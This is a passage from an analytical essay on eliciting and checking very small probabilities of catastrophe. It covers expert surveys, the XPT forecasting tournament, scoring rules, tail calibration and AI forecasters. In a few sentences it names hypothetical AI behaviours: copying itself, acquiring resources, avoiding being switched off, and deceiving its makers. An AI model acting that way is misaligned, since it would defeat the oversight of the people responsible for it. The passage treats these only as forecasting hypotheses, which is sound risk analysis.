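Ord and colleagues also recommend testing a method on smaller, more common accidents, where its predictions can be checked against records. They also suggest setting up two teams, one to assess the risk and the other to argue that the danger is real. Kent wrote his 2000 paper in the role of the second team and found several loopholes, some of which nobody had considered before.

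He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to carry out such checks long before it was due to start. At Brookhaven, as he understood it, the US government based its approval partly on the first version of the review. As far as he knew, the laboratory did not seek approval again after the reviewers withdrew their reassurances, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version.

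## Asking people for a very small probability

There is no record or measurement of how likely a disaster is if a safety argument turns out to be wrong, so an analyst has to rely on her own judgement or an expert's. The same is true of most steps in the chains people use to estimate AI risk, and of the whole risk when nobody trusts any chain. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* covers expert elicitation (asking experts for estimates in a structured way) and opinion polling alongside fault trees and simple models.

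Anyone who asks people for a very small probability has to choose how to ask the question and how to combine the answers. Either choice can move the result from one side of 0.1 percent to the other without anyone changing their mind.

### Percentages, odds and comparisons

Most surveys ask for a percentage, and people who answer in whole numbers can't go below 1 percent without saying zero. When the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 percent, though the median was about 15 percent (described in Rethink Priorities, 2024). Some people who write "1 percent" mean one chance in a hundred and others probably mean "hardly any chance", but you can't tell which from the answer.

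In a second format, people fill in the blank in "1 in ___", which makes one in a million as easy to write as one in a hundred.

A third method gives people known risks for comparison, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. An interviewer can also narrow the range in steps, first asking whether the risk lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 or between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. She can then check whether the answers are consistent. If someone gives 1 percent to extinction from any disease and 0.8 percent to extinction from natural diseases, she can ask whether he really thinks natural diseases account for 80 percent of the risk.

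### Five answers and three averages

Suppose five experts estimate the same risk at 5, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001 percent. The mean is 1.2 percent, well above the bound. The median, the middle answer, is 0.1 percent.

Another common average is the geometric mean of the odds. We multiply the five odds and take the fifth root, which is the same as averaging the log odds. The five answers are 4.2, 6.6, 10.0, 13.3 and 19.9 bits against the catastrophe. They average 10.8 bits, or about 1,800 to 1 against, which is a probability of 0.056 percent. So the combined estimate from the same five people can be above, on or below the bound, depending on which average we use.

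The averages also react differently when one person changes their answer:

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five answers as given | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.056% |
| The highest answer becomes 50 percent | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| The lowest answer becomes one in a trillion | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.0035% |

When five people give very different small probabilities, the highest answer largely determines the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is sensitive to both very high and very low answers, and a single answer of exactly zero makes it zero regardless of the other four.

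The right average depends on why the experts disagree. If each holds a different theory and any of the five could be right, they are like the rival views discussed earlier, and a government needs the mean of their probabilities. If they all judged the same evidence and each expert's odds are off by a random factor, averaging the log odds cancels much of the error.

People who regularly combine forecasts tend to distrust the mean. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends removing badly calibrated outliers and taking the geometric mean of the odds, or using the median if the outliers have to stay. The post had also suggested a correction that pulls the result closer to zero, because it worked on data from the forecasting site Metaculus, but the author withdrew it when a new test no longer showed an advantage. A method that works well on questions with answers like 20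 or 70 percent may not be the best at 0.1 percent, where people's answers can differ by factors of thousands.

A person who reports 0.056 percent as the probability to act on must give at most about 1 percent weight to the expert who said 5 percent, and should be able to say what that expert got wrong.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters usually improve through feedback and win prizes for accuracy, but a forecast about extinction by 2100 can't be scored in time to provide either. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described this mismatch between forecasting tournaments and extreme risks. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Ezra Karger is research director, ran a tournament designed to get around it.

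The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts about the near future, and 80 were experts on particular dangers or on extreme risks in general. The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They later joined teams, argued about the forecasts and revised them. Each team also wrote up the best case for its median forecast and the cases for higher and lower figures.

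For forecasts about dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for good written reasons.

The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives the median estimates for 2100. The estimates for AI come from Hadshar, those for nuclear risk from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, those for pathogens from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and those for the total from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

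| Extinction by 2100 from | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

Someone who wants to say "below 0.1 percent" can cite the superforecasters on nuclear war and engineered pathogens, but not on AI. The experts' medians don't support that claim for any of the three.

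The pathogen figures are the weakest. The organisers worried that a debate about engineered diseases might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about these diseases only in surveys before and after the tournament and did not collect written reasons. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the first survey, but only seven answered the second, which produced the 1 percent figure. The superforecasters' median fell by about a factor of ten between the two surveys, while the experts' rose slightly.

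The superforecasters' answers also don't fit together very well. Their median probabilities of extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 0.47 percent, but their median for extinction from any cause, asked separately, was 1 percent. Medians don't have to add up, and some forecasters may have allowed for unlisted dangers, but the gap of about half a percentage point is still about five times the size of a 0.1 percent bound.

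Neither group was a random sample. The organisers recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk. Worry about extinction is common in the effective altruism movement, and 42 percent of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with.

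The participants who best predicted other people's answers estimated lower risks. In the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.088 percent, just under the bound. But that group had only 16 members, and superforecasters outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Many superforecasters know each other and have discussed forecasts for years, so this skill may have little to do with judging risks from AI.

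Months of argument changed few minds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* observed that the two groups disagreed about things that had never happened, but gave similar answers where there was a clear past record, as with global warming or the number of health emergencies the World Health Organization declares.

### When the public answered in odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

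In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then had to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was now 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

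The first figure had fallen by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. Each shift is more than 19 bits, almost the distance from even odds to one in a million. With eight billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530.

The public's second answer, odds of 1 in 15 million, is also hard to defend, even if the earlier percentages were inflated. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years, which is a chance of about 1 in 380,000 between 2022 and 2100. For the odds to be right, humanity would need at least a 97 percent chance of surviving a mass extinction, and nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI would have to add almost nothing to the risk.

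The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which caused the drop. One reader of the results blamed the format. We see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where they mostly run from 5 to 95, and we see "1 in N" in lotteries. So 0.1 percent sounds low, while 1 in 1,000 sounds high, even though they are equal. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" will write 1 percent when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for "1 in N".

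Another reader suspected the examples. The medians of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are only slightly beyond the newborn president, as if people had decided that extinction was a bit less likely than the rarest thing they could see. (This would also happen if they had made a sensible comparison, so it doesn't prove that the examples misled them.)

The readers proposed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. One group would see the lightning and newborn president examples as percentages (0.0003 and 0.00001 percent) and answer in percentages. Another would see only common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100), and answer in odds. If the first group's answers stayed near 5 percent, the format would be responsible, and if they dropped into the millionths, the examples would be responsible.

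### Are trained forecasters immune?

The organisers tried the odds version only on the public. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be very large. If switching to odds divided the superforecasters' figure for AI by 1,000 instead of 600,000, the figure would fall from 0.38 percent to about 1 in 260,000.

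Superforecasters are willing to give very small probabilities. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001 percent, and for 2100 their highest answer was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero answer. The figures in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* imply that there were also 31 answers of zero across four extinction questions, 25 of them from superforecasters. Most of the people who answered zero were presumably rounding.

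The background material may have influenced the answers too. Participants who forecast AI risk saw seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 percent. The experts' median of 3 percent is close to that, though the experts may simply have agreed with those estimates.

Karger said in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The institute has since promised to work on better methods for such forecasts.

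### Twenty-two people and a gap of 250 times

After the tournament, the institute brought together 22 people with opposite views on AI. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thought that by the end they understood each other's arguments, but they had hardly changed their views.

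The organisers looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the groups' estimates closer together. Even the best question would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, on average. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent if an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They gave such a finding about a 1 percent chance of happening by 2030.

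Asking a sceptic how an evaluator's finding would change their odds is a good way to ask about a small probability, because it shows what the number depends on. A sceptic who would move from odds of 999 to 1 against catastrophe to odds of 99 to 1 is treating the finding as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10. If the evaluator later reports that finding, anyone who learns of it can work out what odds the sceptic should now give.

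The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction or some other very bad outcome, such as the death of half of humanity, within 1,000 years. The 1,000-year question covers more outcomes, so the sceptics' 30 percent isn't directly comparable with their 0.1 percent, but the lower figure seems to reflect in large part a belief that the danger will come later, rather than that AI is safe.

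### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
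|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, or about 6 bits of evidence. That overstates the evidence, because one surge in AI progress produced all four results, and anyone who missed the surge was bound to be wrong about all four.

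The experts lost their advantage on questions about climate technology, where both groups expected too much and the experts were further off. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot.

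Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on extinction, so the institute could not use it, as it had hoped, to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. Nobody can dismiss either the 0.38 percent or the 3 percent estimate by pointing to the forecasters' scores. The next large batch of questions, several of them about AI, resolves in 2030.

The superforecasters' own answers connect the speed of AI progress to its danger, although being wrong about one is not the same as being wrong about the other. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median probability of 0.225 percent for extinction from AI by 2100. When they assumed that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the world as much as that would, their median rose to 1 percent. A superforecaster who gave those two answers in 2022, and who now thinks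 such systems are almost certain to arrive by 2070, should put the risk at about 1 percent, even if they are no more pessimistic about what the systems would do.

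## Checking whether small probabilities come true as often as stated

Nobody will learn whether 0.38 percent or 3 percent was the better forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 in time to act on the answer. But if a forecaster often assigns a probability of 0.1 percent to events that resolve within months, other people can check whether about one in a thousand of those events happens.

### How many claims it takes

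Suppose a critic suspects that the events a forecaster rates at 0.1 percent really happen 1 percent of the time. When one of them fails to happen, the forecaster had given that outcome 99.9 percent and the critic had given it 99 percent. The non-event therefore favours the forecaster by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. If the events are independent, these ratios multiply, and a run of *n* non-events favours the forecaster by 20 to 1 when

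> (0.999/0.99)^*n* = 20

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* = 2.996/0.00905, or about 330. If the critic suspects 0.2 percent instead, the ratio is only 0.999/0.998, its logarithm is 0.0010015, and *n* is about 3,000. (The rule of three gives nearly the same number, because it also separates two rates that are 0.1 percentage points apart.)

Both figures assume that none of the events happens. A single event would be ten times as likely on the critic's 1 percent as on the forecaster's 0.1 percent, so it would divide the odds in her favor by ten, and she would need about 254 more non-events to make up for it. Even an accurate forecaster should expect some events. Against the 1 percent critic, her average gain per claim is 0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303, or 0.00674, so she needs on average 2.996/0.00674, or about 445, claims.

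| Rate the critic suspects, when the forecaster says 0.1 percent | Non-events in a row that give 20 to 1 | Chance that an accurate forecaster has such a run | Claims an accurate forecaster needs on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 97% | 30 |
| 1% | 331 | 72% | 445 |
| 0.2% | 2,991 | 5% | about 9,700 |

A short record can therefore reveal a gross error but not an error of a factor of two. Even 330 claims take more than six years to collect at one a week, and they have to be independent. Someone who assigns a 0.1 percent probability to war between each of 330 pairs of countries has made far fewer than 330 independent claims, because one large war could make dozens of them wrong at once.

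### What the usual scores reward

Most forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true rate is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, her average score is

> *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term applies even to a perfect forecaster, so the penalty for being wrong about the rate is (*p* − *q*)². For someone who says 0.1 percent when the true rate is 1 percent, that penalty is 0.009², or 0.000081.

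The logarithmic score charges a forecaster −ln of the probability she gave to whatever happened. The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms, so that one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. For the same mistake, the average extra charge is

> 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.014 nats

| True rate | Stated probability | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty, in nats |
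|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | one in a million | 0.0001 | 0.082 |
| 1% | zero | 0.0001 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, forecasting 60 percent for a fair coin toss adds 123 times as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 0.1 percent for a 1 percent risk. Under the logarithmic score, it adds about one and a half times as much. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is also the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. If the true rate is 1 percent, a forecaster who says 0.1 percent accumulates an average of 3 nats of extra penalty over about 213 claims, which is evidence of 20 to 1 that the rate is 1 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

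Winning a tournament scored by Brier is therefore almost no evidence that a forecaster's smallest probabilities are accurate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events that happen 5 percent of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses wins with a lower average of about 0.1.

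When there are few questions, an overconfident forecaster will also often outscore an accurate one by luck. Suppose the true risk is 1 percent on each of 50 independent questions. There is a 60 percent chance that none of the events happens, and in that case someone who says 0.1 percent every time will do better on either score than someone who says 1 percent.

A calibration check that averages over all probabilities can hide large relative errors in the small ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) grades AI forecasters by *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a forecaster gives events a 0.1 percent chance and they happen 1 percent of the time, the gap is 0.9 percentage points. That is small compared with the gaps people have at 60 or 70 percent, even though the events happen ten times as often as she said.

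A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1 percent chance of becoming pope is certain to be perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5 percent to each of the other 95. Her calibration is worse, since one in five of her 10 percent claims comes true, but her forecast is more useful. Her logarithmic score reflects this and is better by 2.4 nats, or about 11 to 1.

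The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero for an event that then happens, so organisers often set a floor on the probabilities used in scoring. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *ALPHABET* that a score with a floor no longer strictly rewards honesty. With a floor at 1 percent, for example, forecasts of 0.1 percent and 1 percent receive the same score.

Mistakes in recording the outcomes matter even more. Paleka and colleagues cite an automated system that recorded the wrong outcome for between 1 and 5 percent of questions. If 1 percent of outcomes are wrong, events that happen 0.1 percent of the time will appear to happen about 1.1 percent of the time, and a forecaster will score best by saying 1.1 percent. Nobody can therefore test claims of 0.1 percent on data with an error rate above 0.1 percent.

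### People who were certain

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people who give extreme odds are right as often as those odds imply. Paid volunteers chose one of two answers to each question and then gave the odds that they had chosen correctly. Some questions asked which of two causes of death was more common, and others tested general knowledge.

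| Stated odds of being right | Errors if the odds were accurate | Errors about causes of death | Errors in general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% | 20% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% | 10% | 6% |

The volunteers made fewer errors when they claimed to be surer, so their odds carried some information. But the error rate only halved between odds of 1,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, when it should have fallen by a factor of a thousand. The volunteers were also willing to stake money on their odds.

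Later researchers objected that the choice of questions exaggerates overconfidence in such results. People are most overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on very easy ones. Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting reported in 1991 that overconfidence disappeared when they drew German cities at random and asked people which of two was larger.

At extreme odds, a few tricky questions can make a well-calibrated person look far too confident. Suppose someone is 999 to 1 sure of each of 10,000 everyday facts and is wrong about ten of them, the number expected at those odds. A quiz writer who likes surprising answers picks 100 of these facts and happens to include all ten errors. She will get 10 percent of the quiz wrong, a hundred times the error rate her odds imply.

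So the table shows that people felt just as certain about questions that had misled them as about those that hadn't, but it doesn't show how often claims of 1,000 to 1 odds fail in general. The question of whether a new technology is dangerous is probably more like the quiz writer's questions than like one about a random everyday fact, because people ask it only when there are arguments on both sides.

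Practice helps too. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* mentions evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All of them regularly learn how their judgements turned out.

### Finding errors without knowing the answer

All these tests need questions with known answers, but when people contradict each other, some of them must be wrong even if nobody knows the answer. About 250 LessWrong readers were either at least 99.9 percent sure that intelligent aliens exist or at least 99.9 percent sure that they don't. At least 80 of these readers, or 32 percent, had to be wrong. Each had allowed at most a 0.1 percent chance of error, so the group made at least 320 times as many errors as it expected.

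This gives only a minimum, because if all 250 had agreed, the method would have found no errors even if they were all wrong. It also can't show which group reasoned badly.

Disagreements about catastrophe are rarely this clear-cut. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.1 percent chance and the worried group gave it 25 percent, but neither group was necessarily making a mistake as obvious as the ones about aliens. Survival until 2100 would favour the sceptics' forecast by only 1.33 to 1 (0.999/0.75), while extinction would favour the worried group's by 250 to 1.

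### Calibration in the tail

Weather forecasters make enough predictions to test small probabilities, and statisticians have recently used their records to study "tail calibration". In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) define forecasts of a quantity such as rainfall as tail calibrated if values above a high threshold occur as often as the forecasts implied and exceed the threshold by the predicted amounts.

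We can check small probabilities by adding them up and comparing the total with the number of events that occurred. If forecasts for 1,000 days each gave a 0.2 percent chance of more than 50 mm of rain, we would expect two such days. Eight such days would mean that the forecasts understated the risk by a factor of four, even if they were accurate about drizzle.

Allen and colleagues applied this to 81,548 one-day forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They compared two methods of correcting the raw forecasts, each of which assumed a different shape for the distribution of rainfall. Both were well calibrated by the usual checks, and one was about 1 percent more accurate overall. But that method was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain, because its distribution gave too little probability to extremes. The other method did much better for heavy rain.

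About 0.5 percent of past measurements had exceeded the highest threshold, 15 mm, so even this record contains only around 400 cases above it. A threshold that only 0.1 percent had exceeded would leave about 80 cases, many of them from the same few storms.

No choice of score can replace this count. Mathematicians have proved that for any proper score, meaning one that rewards honest probabilities, some forecast with the wrong tail does almost as well as the truth. For example, a forecaster can change her distribution only for rainfall so heavy that it occurs once in a million days, and even if she is wildly wrong there, her average score will hardly change. Allen and colleagues proved that using several scores at once doesn't help. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) therefore suggests measuring miscalibration in the tail separately and penalising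 it when training a model.

How good a forecasting system looks can depend on how it is checked. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI weather systems on temperatures and winds that broke local records in 2022. For heat and cold, they scored better than the leading physics-based system at almost every forecast range. Yet a system with the better score could still give record-breaking weather too much or too little probability in total.

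Van Velthoven and colleagues also warn against judging forecasts only on the extremes that happened, because even an ideal forecast of the average will look too low on those days. The same mistake is easy to make with disasters. If a perfectly calibrated expert assigns a probability of 0.1 percent to each of 10,000 possible disasters, about ten will happen, and a critic who counts only those ten can make her look badly calibrated.

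These systems estimate a probability by running the forecast many times and counting how many runs produce the event. With 64 runs, the smallest nonzero estimate is 1.6 percent, so the raw count can't yield an estimate of 0.1 percent.

Other fields have tested less of the tail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of general-purpose AI models for predicting data series, checked the most extreme tenth at each end and left the most extreme thousandth for future work. Errors can go in either direction. *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (2025) found that US government forecasts for the strongest and rarest flares tended to be too high.

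### Language models as forecasters

AI language models could produce the thousands of claims that people don't have time to make. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated test of AI forecasting, gave models 1,000 questions at a time and people only 200.

By July 2026 the best AI systems on that test were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026. But both sides are arguing about average accuracy, and the institute's announcement gives no separate results for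 very low probabilities.

The human forecasters' records in this comparison are too small to show whether events given a 0.1 percent probability happen that rarely. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counted only 57 resolved questions from prediction markets and similar sites in the superforecasters' record. If the superforecasters had given all 57 events a 0.1 percent probability and none had happened, that result would be only 1.7 times as likely under a true rate of 0.1 percent as under a true rate of 1 percent. For the 99 questions that both Metaculus's professionals and AI systems answered in spring 2026 (*FutureEval Spring Results*), the same result would be 2.5 times as likely.

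The AI records are longer, with up to 3,076 market questions each. About half of the questions had a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, and a few hundred very low forecasts could be enough to distinguish 0.1 percent from 1 percent. But Dominus grouped all the near-certain questions together, which mixes claims of 4 percent with claims of 0.1 percent. Meteorologists avoid this by using narrower groups at the low end, as *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (2026) does.

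Dominus's findings are discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on AI systems for near-certain forecasts. The systems saw the market price before answering, yet 442 of the 527 entries he tested scored significantly worse than they would have by repeating it. On average, the entries did worse relative to the market when the market's probability was close to 0% or 100% than when it was nearer 50%.

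Many successful AI forecasters avoid extreme probabilities, likely because one misread question can wipe out a season's gains. In a Metaculus survey of the autumn 2025 tournament, 47 percent of the top 15 prize winners had set a minimum and maximum for their systems' forecasts, compared with 29 percent of the lower half of winners.

The logarithmic score shows why a cap makes sense. Saying 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent gains 0.009 nats if the event doesn't happen and loses 2.3 nats if it does. The lower forecast improves the expected score only when the chance of the event is below about 0.39 percent, including the chance that the system has misunderstood the question. A system that confuses yes with no once in 200 questions should therefore never say 0.1 percent, however strong its evidence seems.

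Tests on past events introduce another distortion, because some researchers generate questions from old news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues mention a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked that beforehand. A forecaster who sensibly gave 0.1 percent to every question of this kind could score very poorly on such a test, because it would mostly include the events that happened and leave out the many that didn't.

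### From ordinary questions to an unprecedented catastrophe

A bad record on ordinary questions is a good reason to distrust a forecaster's small probabilities. If one in 20 of the events she rates at 0.1 percent happens, her 0.1 percent for extinction deserves little weight. A good record shows that she doesn't give such numbers carelessly and that by "0.1 percent" she means roughly one in a thousand.

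How far a good forecasting record on one subject carries over to another depends on how similar the subjects are. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* contrasts weather forecasters, who see rain on 70 percent of the days they rate at 70 percent, with political experts, whose confidence was a poor guide to what happened. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but nobody can get such regular feedback on extinction forecasts. In the existential risk tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes the questions that resolve in 2030 will show whether people who are accurate about the near future are also accurate five to eight years ahead, though that is still far short of 2100.

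More forecasts on ordinary subjects can't show whether a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate for an unprecedented technology. Suppose one view is that the events she rates at 0.1 percent happen 0.1 percent of the time on every subject. A second view is that this is true of ordinary subjects, but that when she says 0.1 percent about an unprecedented technology, the real figure is 5 percent. Both views predict the same record on elections, storms and share prices, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 whether she has made 300 such forecasts or three million.

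To distinguish between the two views, she has to make other claims that depend on the same reasoning as her claim about the catastrophe. If she thinks a technology is safe because its safeguards catch dangerous faults, she can predict how often they will miss lesser faults, and engineers can plant some and count the misses. If she predicts a miss rate of 0.1 percent and a critic predicts 1 percent, about 330 independent faults without a miss would favour her figure by 20 to 1. She would still have to argue that the safeguards will work as well against a fault that could kill everyone.

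## Deciding who owes reasons when no method settles the number

Two people can read the same records, models and surveys and still disagree about whether a new technology has a 0.01 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction this century. The argument then usually turns to whether those who predict extinction must supply the evidence, or those who want to take the risk must first show that it is small.

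They both overlook the option of not committing to either figure. Someone who finds the case for 10 percent weak has a good reason not to believe that figure, but "the risk is below 0.1 percent" is a new claim, and a bad argument for a high number doesn't support it.

### A case against every number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all existing estimates of extinction risk from AI. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: with past cases, with a reliable theory, or with a record of good judgement. In their view, extinction from AI has no comparable past cases, no theory like the physics behind asteroid estimates, and no forecasters with a relevant track record. The estimates also vary widely. In the existential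 risk tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph.

They also argue that when a state limits people's freedom, it owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one.

All three of their objections apply equally to low figures. A minister who permits a technology because someone put the risk at 0.01 percent has no past cases, theory or track record to point to either. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they say we can't know whether the forecasts are too high. But they discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk, for instance because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. In a footnote, they acknowledge reasons why forecasters might also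 underestimate it, but find them less persuasive and set them aside. They say the "burden of evidence is thus asymmetric" because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates.

This is a reasonable principle about who should justify a law, but it isn't evidence about the risk. A government that follows it will leave the technology unrestricted without having learned that the risk is below 0.1 percent. Other fields assign the burden differently. In medicine, a company has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. People who never agreed to a risk of extinction could ask the same of an AI developer.

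One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also applies to the essay's own claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know which policies raise it.

Their most technical argument is that nobody would notice if forecasters routinely overestimated the probability of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1 percent. By their calculation, the first would need about 100 million forecasts to reliably beat the second on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

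Counting outcomes would reveal the fault much sooner. In their example the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the events that the cautious forecaster rates at 1 percent happen about 0.5 percent of the time. The outcomes of around 1,900 such forecasts would favour 0.5 percent over 1 percent by 20 to 1. Only one forecast in a hundred is that low, so she would have to make about 190,000 in total. Hardly anyone makes that many, so their worry that overestimates could go unnoticed is sound in practice, but it doesn't show that forecasters make them.

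### Evidence that fits both theories

In 2026 a writer on AI risk argued that more data of the usual kind wouldn't help. The writer calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same figure on the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical, even for an asteroid of a size that has never hit the Earth. Astronomers agree on how gravity works, and each new observation is direct evidence of where the asteroid will go (as it was for 2024 YR4), so people who start with different opinions end up with similar ones.

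People who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. Suppose one framework implies that advanced AI will deceive its makers, with a 20 percent risk of extinction, and another implies that institutions will keep it under control, with a risk of 0.01 percent. If both predict the world as it looks today, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so another year without a disaster doesn't change anyone's opinion.

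The table follows two people who accept these figures but start with different opinions about the frameworks.

| | Starts at 9 to 1 for the dangerous framework | Starts at 9 to 1 against it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction at the start | 18% | 2.0% |
| After evidence of 2 to 1 against the dangerous framework | 16% | 1.1% |
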